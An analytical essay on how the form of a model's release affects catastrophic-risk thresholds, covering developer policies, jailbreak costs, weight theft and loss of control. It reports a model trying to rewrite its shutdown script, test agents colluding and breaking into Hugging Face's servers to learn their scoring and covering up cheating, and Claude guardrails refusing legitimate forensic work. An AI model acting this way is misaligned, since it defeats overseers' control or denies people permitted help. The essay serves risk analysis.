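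**Enabling capability** is what the model can do without additional safeguards. The framework gives most attention to bottleneck abilities, those without which a particular harm could not happen. Developers can assess a closed model with its refusals and monitoring in place, but they have to assess an open model by the most a capable outsider could make it do through fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between the same model with and without safeguards widens as models grow, so the form of release should matter more for larger models.

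**Societal resilience** is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It depends partly on cyber defences and on the checks that companies making DNA to order run on those orders. Open release can increase resilience, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines. Whether this reduces the overall risk depends on whether defenders move faster than attackers.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more than that. In the example of the 1,000 attackers, environment and threat source affect how many get help, while capability and resilience affect each one's chance of success. If better screening of DNA orders halved that chance, the risk from the published model would fall from 1% to 0.5%. A model could therefore be too dangerous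 to publish this year and acceptable in five years, with no change to its weights. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for combining the dimensions and recommend a "holistic judgment".

The framework's central claim is therefore that an open model should count as crossing a given threshold at a lower level of "as-released" capability, meaning what the model can do in the form the developer publishes, with its trained refusals intact. The level should be lower partly because fine-tuning can draw more out of the model than a test of the published version would show, and partly because more people can use the model with less supervision. A developer that has already tested a fine-tuned version has accounted for the first reason and needs to lower the threshold only for the second. The framework recommends both worst-case tests and lower thresholds without separating their effects, so a developer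 could count the danger of fine-tuning twice. It also doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. The factor of a hundred in the example came entirely from the assumption that safeguards stop 99% of attempts.

A developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- In the **green zone**, the risk is acceptable even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring.
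- In the **yellow zone**, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give it to vetted researchers, restrict downloads to approved users, or offer it online while deciding about the weights.
- In the **red zone**, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If a model turns out to belong here after publication, only wider defensive measures remain.

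The form of release matters most in the yellow zone. For closed models in this zone, the companion document relies on safeguards that run on the developer's servers, so an open model needs protections that remain in its weights. Tse and colleagues regard removing dangerous material from the training data as one of the most durable protections, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never had. However, a user can still supply some of the missing information while using the model. A model may therefore be tolerable as a service even if there is no acceptable way to release it openly.

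The framework's example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Z.AI said the model could be used for both good and harm, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, which lets other programs use it online. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from the company's announcement in August 2026, so it shows what order Z.AI followed but is weak evidence that the order made anyone safer.

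Staged release can reduce risk in two ways. The developer may discover a problem in time to cancel publication, and defenders get time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on the danger. Security partners who find a software flaw with the model's help may be able to fix it within weeks, before attackers have the weights. A few weeks would help much less against a new pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

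### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the downloadable R1 model, adopted similar ideas as company policy on 3 December 2026. Its policy summary commits it to keep releasing open-weight models but sets conditions for its most capable ones. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy draws on red-line categories from the same companion document that Tse and colleagues use. These categories cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

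DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models separately in each area of risk, because a model with mediocre overall scores might still be exceptionally good at hacking.

| Level | Ability in an area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
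| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety, and approval by the committee |

Exame (2026) notes that permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not authorise the company to publish the files, which need separate approval. The same model can therefore be approved for online access and refused for download on the same day. This separation is the clearest case of a developer acting on the view that the form of release decides. Exame also notes that DeepSeek has not announced the closure of any particular model.

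Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service. In an evaluation that Concordia AI published in November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. The result challenges the decision by Tse and colleagues to leave loss of control out of their framework for lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Trying to rewrite a shutdown script in a test is far from escaping human control, but the result suggests that a service's filters can help against this danger as well as against misuse.

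Testing a model without its filters shows what someone would have when they first download it, before any further training. Tse and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, in which testers also fine-tune the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. DeepSeek also considers whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so. The lack of such a tendency is important when a model acts on its own, but it is much less reassuring about misuse, since someone with the weights can train the model to behave differently.

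At L3 the policy reverses the usual presumption, so the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show a margin of safety between the red line and the risk that remains after all protective measures. If it cannot, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It might still offer the model online, because that decision has its own assessment.

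"Margin of safety" is a term from engineering, where it usually comes with a number. A crane that can lift ten tonnes and has a permitted load of five has a margin that anyone can check. DeepSeek acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing the full analysis of a model's margin. Outsiders can therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin without knowing how wide it was or whether other experts would have found one.

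DeepSeek does make the judgement more disciplined than an informal opinion. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that each risk estimate must record the severity and likelihood of the harm, the sources of uncertainty, and the marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. The teams that evaluate models are independent of those that release them, and each published model must come with a statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for release. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations staff, so some of them work for the parts of the company that benefit from a release. The committee may also invite outside experts.

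Even an incomplete procedure would be a change from common practice. An analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Actualno also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. Changing the model in this way makes publication less dangerous without changing the form of release, as long as nobody restores the lost abilities.

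DeepSeek's comparison with other models creates a further difficulty. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, the best closed model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 65. The new model is at L2. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and needs only the standard assessment. This is reasonable because publishing a weaker model adds little risk. But if several companies followed the same rule, they could gradually increase the danger from publicly available models, with each release looking acceptable beside the last. Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. DeepSeek's requirement to record cumulative risk should help if it can stop an L1 release.

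### The rules at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepSeek's policy is unusual in having a separate set of levels for publishing weights. Other developers mostly start from a dangerous outcome or ability and then consider release.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta says its standards apply to all its most advanced models, whether it releases them openly, through a controlled API or in closed form. This is compatible with the view that the form of release decides, because a single standard for outcomes can produce different verdicts for different forms of release. If the standard is that a model must not lead to a catastrophic outcome, it is harder to meet with an openly released model than with one under restricted access, because open release makes such outcomes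 more likely.

Meta's original framework, from 2025, leaned more openly towards release as the deciding factor, at least according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post interpreted the framework to mean that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private and offer the model, if at all, through an API with protections. Meta would stop development only if it could not reduce the danger and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. The word "uniquely" made the rule depend on competitors. If a rival's model enabled the same outcome, Meta's would no longer meet that condition, even though it was as capable as before. The post also called the commitment very general and the proposed protections unpromising.

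Google DeepMind and OpenAI organise their policies around capability thresholds, as do most of the developers compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its framework, a model that reaches one should have better protection against theft of its weights, as well as measures against misuse. Google DeepMind also publishes the weights of smaller models, called Gemma, but it could hardly publish weights that it is supposed to protect from theft, so its security rule in effect prevents the open release of its most dangerous models.

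OpenAI's policy has a similar effect, although it has no special threshold for open weights. A closed service can meet the requirement for safeguards at the High level with measures on the company's servers, while an open-weight model can rely only on safeguards that remain in the weights. OpenAI can therefore approve a model as a service but refuse to publish its weights. To estimate how dangerous outsiders could make an open-weight model, the company has fine-tuned one for harmful tasks.

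All these rules allow the form of release to affect the decision, but they define danger differently. DeepSeek assigns its L-levels by comparing a model's abilities with those of other models, so L3 means that a model is at the frontier, not necessarily that it could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's ratings are meant to identify dangerous abilities regardless of what other companies have released. Meta considers the harm that might follow. A company could therefore refuse to publish a model under one policy but find no exceptional danger in it under another.

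### Mythos, Fable and Astra

Two American companies have had to apply such ideas to models that they considered unusually dangerous.

Someone who thinks that the form of release decides can argue that Anthropic reduced the risk from Claude Mythos Preview by restricting it to selected partners. The users were few and easy to identify, and anyone who misused the model had an account, a contract and a reputation to lose. This left fewer potential attackers for Anthropic's filters to stop. On this view, Mythos Preview could stay below a catastrophic threshold that it might have crossed if anyone could download it.

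The decision also complicates the division between open and closed release. Anthropic could have offered the model to everyone through its website while keeping the weights private, but chose not to. If closed access were enough to make a model safe, Anthropic would not have needed to choose the users. The risk of a closed model therefore depends on the kind of closed access, and the view works best when applied to every form of release. A model could then be acceptable for a hundred vetted organisations, too dangerous for a public service, and more dangerous still as a download.

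Anthropic later offered one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards. This is close to an ideal case for the view, because the underlying model is the same. If one version poses a greater risk of misuse, the difference must come from the safeguards and the people who have access. A single verdict on the underlying model would hide that difference. Someone deciding whether to offer Fable to a school, or worried about vetted users of Mythos, needs to know about the safeguards on that particular version.

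The same case shows that separate verdicts on the two products are useful for judging misuse but not theft, because both products share the same model. Thieves who stole the underlying weights would not get Fable's filters with them, so strengthening the safeguards on one version would not limit what they could do. And because Anthropic offers both versions, the danger from its closed access includes misuse of either one as well as theft. The company cannot cite the safer version as proof that the whole arrangement is safe.

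OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra despite giving it the company's highest danger rating. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it had previously been unable to rule out. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

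The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy reserves the Critical cyber level for abilities such as finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra's Critical rating describes only its abilities, while the decision to sell access to it concerns what users can get it to do. OpenAI must have judged that the restrictions reduced the risk far enough. Astra therefore counts as a model that requires the strictest precautions but not, in OpenAI's judgement, as one too dangerous to offer with those precautions in place.

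This decision is good evidence of how OpenAI uses its own categories, but poor evidence that the restrictions work. The company had spent a great deal on the model and would have lost revenue if a Critical rating had prevented all sales. Its judgement may still be right, but outsiders have reason to want to see the tests that support it. The rating also does not establish that publishing Astra would cause a civilisational catastrophe, because an attack could do immense damage to software and infrastructure without killing anything like a tenth of humanity.

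The two companies' decisions support a limited version of the view. Both treated access as a factor in risk, and both would presumably have considered a public download more dangerous than the access they allowed. But they did not assume that closed access alone made a model safe. Their caution fits the idea that a closed model can fall below a threshold, but only after the developer has chosen the model's users and safeguards with that threshold in mind.

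### Dependence on controls that may fail

A closed model stays below the threshold only while its safeguards work, and how well they work is hard to measure. In the example, the safeguards stopped 99% of 1,000 attempts and kept the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%. If they stopped only 90%, a hundred people would get the model's help, and the chance would be 0.1%, exactly the regulator's limit. If they stopped half, it would be about 0.5%. The model would then be over the threshold, even though its weights, users and stated form of release had not changed. The developer might not notice, because it can count only the attempts it caught.

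The percentage may also fall suddenly. The example assumes that the safeguards stop a steady share of attackers, but attackers share methods, and one way around a filter can help many of them until the company closes it. Theft of the weights would cause an even more abrupt fall, because the thief could run the model without any of the server-side safeguards. The danger of theft probably also grows with the model's abilities, since a model that can break into well-defended systems is far more attractive to a foreign intelligence service than one that writes advertisements. The models that depend most on secure weights are therefore likely to face the most determined thieves.

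Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that their estimate for closed access can include jailbreaks, dishonest employees and theft, since they never claimed that privacy alone makes a model safe. If the total risk is still below the threshold, the model does not count as a catastrophic risk for now. Tse and colleagues allow closed models higher thresholds, with the similar reservation that this assumes effective internal governance.

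The answer is sound, but it makes the verdict harder to reach, because someone has to know how well the safeguards work against real attackers, how well the company protects its weights and whether it will keep paying for both. The developer holds most of that information and also profits from a favourable verdict. Developers do not seem satisfied with their present controls. 程 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day, at the start of December 2026, that they would slow their work so that they could strengthen the security of their weights and their research on keeping models to their intended aims. According to 刘, Anthropic had already postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

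## The view that the model counts even while it is closed

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their work to protect their weights, which suggests they doubted that closed access already made their models safe. Their doubts are a reason to count a dangerous model as a catastrophic risk from the day it exists. A developer that waits until it publishes the model to count the risk can no longer do much about the danger.

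People who take this view can accept that open release makes things worse, but they argue that developers underestimate the risk of a closed model because either *b* or *q* in the earlier formula is larger than it looks. Users can get past safeguards, thieves can steal weights, and rivals can publish models with the same abilities. Some AI systems might also do great harm before anyone outside the company has used them.

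### Getting past the safeguards

Safety testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards that work on most harmful requests of some kind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of the better-protected model. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, and every system the institute tested still had some weakness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request it tried. Several hours of expert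 work would not deter a group planning mass murder.

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one by their method would cost more than $14,000.

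FAR.AI warns that the two stronger results do not certify those models as secure. Its testers held some attacks back, and the prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. On the other hand, the prices measure how hard it is to get an answer, and an answer is still a long way from a working weapon.

Other evidence suggests that people can get around the safeguards on closed models. Tse and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, which can override its refusals even though the weights stay private. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

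Defenders of closed access reply that, even after a jailbreak, someone trying to make a pathogen would need help for weeks or months, and would have to ask for it through an account the company can watch. Because Anthropic could watch its accounts, it was able to ban those behind the possible biological weapons work it disclosed in September 2026, and then strengthen its safeguards. That same month, the security company Mindgard got past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, and alerted its developer, Moonshot. According to CBS News, Mindgard had heard nothing back. Even a prompt reply would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

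Closed access also lets a developer take the more drastic step of withdrawing a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The White House responded with export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos because the rule was too complex to comply with any other way. Forkast reports that the government lifted the controls on 1 July.

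Repairing the safeguards faster lowers the risk. Suppose each of the 1,000 attackers in the earlier example has a one-in-100,000 chance of success if the model helps. The safeguards stop 99% of attempts, but 60 days after each repair someone finds and shares a jailbreak that defeats them completely until the company repairs them again. If the repair takes a week, the safeguards are down about a tenth of the time. About 113 people then get the model's help, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.11%, slightly above the regulator's limit of 0.1%. If the repair takes a day, about 26 people get help, and the chance is 0.026%.

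Both figures are far below the 1% for a published model, whose safeguards cannot be restored once removed. Both are calculated as if attackers arrive at random and need only one session. The true risk would be higher if patient attackers waited for the next jailbreak, and lower if their projects needed months of help, because most jailbreaks would stop working before the projects were finished.

Anthropic's disclosure shows that a company can catch some misuse, but not what share it catches. The people it caught had been using the model until it noticed them. The reply therefore refutes the claim that closed access is no safer than publication. It does not establish that a particular closed model is below a regulator's limit, because that depends on the detection rate, which even the developer can only estimate.

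### Stealing the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways attackers might steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a company's defences should stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
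| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's hackers, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To move up the levels, a company might keep fewer copies of the weights, limit which programs can read them, and watch its own staff more closely. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

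Developers claim much less than that. Anthropic designed the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. They were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that single the company out, so Anthropic's claim is close to SL3 but doesn't cover every insider. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels directly. In 2025 it recommended SL2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons or hacking, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These are targets, and a company's actual defences may be better or worse. But an ordinary criminal syndicate could steal a model capable of helping with biological weapons from a company that only just met SL2.

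The usual reply is that no one has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer. This is some evidence that criminals have not stolen any, because they would probably sell or publish what they took. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which would keep a theft secret. A government that stole a model would probably not want to start a pandemic that could kill its own citizens, but it might use the model for cyberattacks or lose its copy to someone less careful.

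With the earlier figures, a closed model reaches the regulator's limit if the chance that someone steals and publishes its weights is just under 1% a year, or about 9% over ten years. The industry has had models worth stealing for only a few years, so nobody can tell from its record whether the true annual rate is above or below that.

This makes theft the strongest argument for counting a closed model, at least for a regulator who looks ten years ahead. Its weakness is that weights become less valuable over time. A theft in the first year could give criminals capabilities they couldn't get anywhere else, but by the eighth year they could probably download a better model.

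### When other developers catch up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. It combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long open-weight models take to match a leading model's score. An average over many subjects can hide unusual skill at something dangerous. Developers can also train models to do well on familiar tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, puts the average lag at about three months.

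The AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately and found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison uses release dates, so it leaves out the time a closed model spends inside the company before release. It is also weak evidence about biology, where the relevant skills and data are different.

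Later open-weight releases fit the same pattern. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to American models at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In November, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reported that a Moonshot model had come within a few points of Mythos 5 on an important hacking test, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos 5. Moonshot had tried to remove dangerous hacking material from the training data. The result suggests that this precaution may work less well for hacking than for biology, where it looks promising, perhaps because so much of hacking is ordinary programming skill.

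The best closed models have also improved. The institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a British security official warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

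Open models may be catching up partly through distillation, which here means training them on closed models' answers. Distillation is hard to prevent because each request may look like ordinary use. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

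Anthropic takes distillation, in which a second model is trained on the first one's answers, seriously enough to have built safeguards against it. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent requests that looked like distillation to an older model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and the Stimson Center reports that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. If distillation shortens the time before an openly released model has the same dangerous ability, a company can hasten that release by selling access to its closed model, and that part of the danger comes from the closed model. It is probably smaller for abilities that the safeguards block, because a second model cannot copy answers that the first one refuses to give.

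The rest of the danger comes from the rival. Suppose a closed model could help someone start a pandemic, and a rival that has never used it will publish an equally capable model in six months. If the first developer deleted its model today, the danger would still arrive in six months. Governments have good reason to prepare for the rival's release, but that release does not make the closed model itself a catastrophic risk.

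Keeping the model closed is still useful on this view, even if this only delays its release. If a public model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, a six-month delay avoids a 0.05% chance. For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, that is 400,000 expected deaths. The risk may not be spread evenly, because the first months could be safer than average if attackers need time to learn what the model can do, or more dangerous if defenders have not caught up.

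A delay is more useful if people spend it improving their defences. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix their own weaknesses. The Stimson Center accepts that this temporary restriction may have been right but doubts that restriction can work for long. It worries that efforts to limit access draw money and attention away from better defences, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main American cyber defence agency. This is a strong argument for spending more on defence but a weaker one against keeping models closed, since a government can do both.

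The claim that an ability will soon be public anyway also assumes both that someone will match the closed model and that they will then publish the weights. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But Chinese regulators were also considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* argues that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing weights but has evidently not yet found the risk unacceptable. Under its new policy, DeepSeek would keep a model private if it could not show a margin of safety. Open models will probably keep improving, but developers won't necessarily release every model with dangerous abilities.

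### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching a network or writing and running code. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability at the time, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack did not require anyone outside OpenAI to have the models' weights.

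That August, after an independent investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own test, even with full access to the models and the servers they ran on. This delay weakens the reply that developers of closed models can detect misuse and repair the damage.

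Safeguards on closed models also hindered the defence. CBS News reports that Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, although it accepts that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. It may be right about volition, but that makes little difference to the risk, because a company that loses data to an intruder is no better off if the intruder had no desires. The scale of the attack is a better reason for doubt. The attack killed nobody, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, which is half of what loss of control means, but OpenAI could still stop them.

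The problem also occurred outside OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in the institute's own hacking tests went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of them. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

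A model that poses a serious danger of this kind is dangerous even when closed. Suppose its risk from misuse is 1% if published and 0.01% if private, as before, but it also has a 0.5% chance of escaping its operators' control and causing a catastrophe, whoever holds the weights. The total risk is then about 1.5% if the developer publishes the model and 0.51% if it does not. Publication makes the model about three times as dangerous instead of a hundred times, and the closed model is well over the regulator's limit of 0.1%.

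This also explains why Tse and colleagues could leave loss of control out of their framework without dismissing it, since they listed only dangers that open release makes worse. They keep the companion document's red lines for loss of control and say they will add it to their list if the evidence changes.

Open release may increase the danger of losing control of a model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, argues that a company's methods for controlling its own systems do nothing for open models that other people run with few precautions. The post gives an argument rather than measurements, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's result, in which a model tried to rewrite a shutdown script more often without its filters. If the post is right, a closed model could already count as a civilisational-catastrophe risk because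 its developer might lose control of it, and releasing it openly would increase that danger.

### Superintelligence under any form of release

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, goes much further. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task) would kill everyone if built with anything like today's methods.

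Their argument starts with training, which strengthens whatever makes a model score well. Developers don't write in its goals line by line, so a system that scores well may have aims quite different from those they wanted. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the system off. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take control, and by assumption it would be better at taking control than people are at stopping it. People learn to make most machines safe by studying failures, but they couldn't do that here because nobody would survive the first one.

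On this argument, keeping the weights private gives little protection, because a system running on the developer's computers could deceive the staff, break into other networks or copy itself elsewhere. MIRI therefore wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Open release still matters to that plan, because a halt is harder to enforce once powerful models are on private machines worldwide.

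The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but critics dispute each of them. Some doubt that training would produce aims so far from the intended ones, and others think developers could find and correct the problem in weaker systems first. The attack on Hugging Face gives the first premise some support, since agents that were supposed to do well on a test broke into another company to learn about the scoring. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a far more capable system.

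MIRI's argument is also about superintelligence, so it does not apply to every dangerous model. A model that could guide a biologist through the hard steps of making a pathogen might be far from able to take over the world. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say and still think that most of this weaker model's danger depends on who can download it.

### Who controls a closed model

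Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, is more hopeful about what closed systems could do against open ones. In an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he suggests that a small developer might release a dangerous open-weight model in 2028. He expects that by then "an army of superintelligences" would probably find any terrorists who used it to build a biological weapon, though he says he is not confident of this. The post replies that such protection would require worldwide surveillance of AI users, which no country could impose alone and which might not arrive in time.

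Even if closed access worked, it would give whoever controlled the models enormous power over everyone else, a danger that grows as the models improve. A government or company with the only copy of a very capable model could use it to spy on opponents, win wars or make itself impossible to remove. Publishing the weights might prevent this by giving other people the same tools.

The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed how much control a single government already has. The Stimson Center notes that the White House acted soon after a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and warns that officials could use safety rules to discipline companies they dislike. Outside testers also depend on that government for access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI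 and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain later said its institute was testing the latest models, but the minister responsible admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not take such access for granted.

According to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, Tang made a similar case for openness in an internal memo, arguing that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight. Tang has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Z.ai competes by giving its models away. He also founded the company with state backing and believes that AI should serve national strategic purposes, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that open models will restrain states.

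Open weights would not distribute power evenly, because a government with large data centres could run far more copies than its citizens could. Authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance, according to the February post. Publication might make it harder for one company to dominate, but it might also help many governments watch their citizens.

Whether this danger makes a closed model a civilisational-catastrophe risk depends on how the term is defined. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would not meet a threshold of a tenth of humanity dead, although many people would consider it one of the worst things that could happen to a civilisation. If the definition includes such a dictatorship, a closed model powerful enough to make one possible already counts. The developer would then have to limit what its own managers and government,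 as well as outsiders, could do with the model.

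## The view that open release falls short of catastrophe, or is worth its risk

Some defenders of open weights think publishing a powerful model would do little harm. Others may want the weights published even if some people die as a result, because they fear a government having the only copy. People often argue both points together, but they are separate claims. The first is that *a* in the formula, the chance of catastrophe once the weights are public, is too low to count. The second is that publication does more good than harm even if *a* is high enough to count. A study showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen would be evidence against the first claim, but someone who makes the second may already have assumed that it could.

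### Past alarms, the gap and the cost of computing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that other models would soon have the same hacking ability. Many people took this as a reason to restrict open-weight models. Nathan Lambert disagreed that week in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his AI newsletter, Interconnects. He thought critics of open-weight models were basing a sweeping policy on too many unknowns.

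Lambert pointed out that people had called open weights extremely dangerous twice before, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. Many had expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable somewhere between those two models, but other bottlenecks turned out to limit disinformation. He doesn't claim that every warning was wrong, since people already use downloadable image models to make deepfakes of others without their consent.

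This record is a reason to trust the people who raise alarms a little less. But it is poor evidence about stronger models, because GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page and Mythos can break into software. It is even weaker evidence about biological risks. Criminals attack computers every day, so if a model greatly helped them, signs of it would soon appear. Attempts at biological terrorism are so rare that several years without one would be likely even if a dangerous model were freely available.

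Lambert also objected that critics treated the gap between open and closed models as fixed. He put the gap at 6 to 18 months and expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. He was less sure about hacking. He thought open models might stay close there because developers can learn a great deal about code from public sources, though he didn't know how much private expertise had gone into Mythos.

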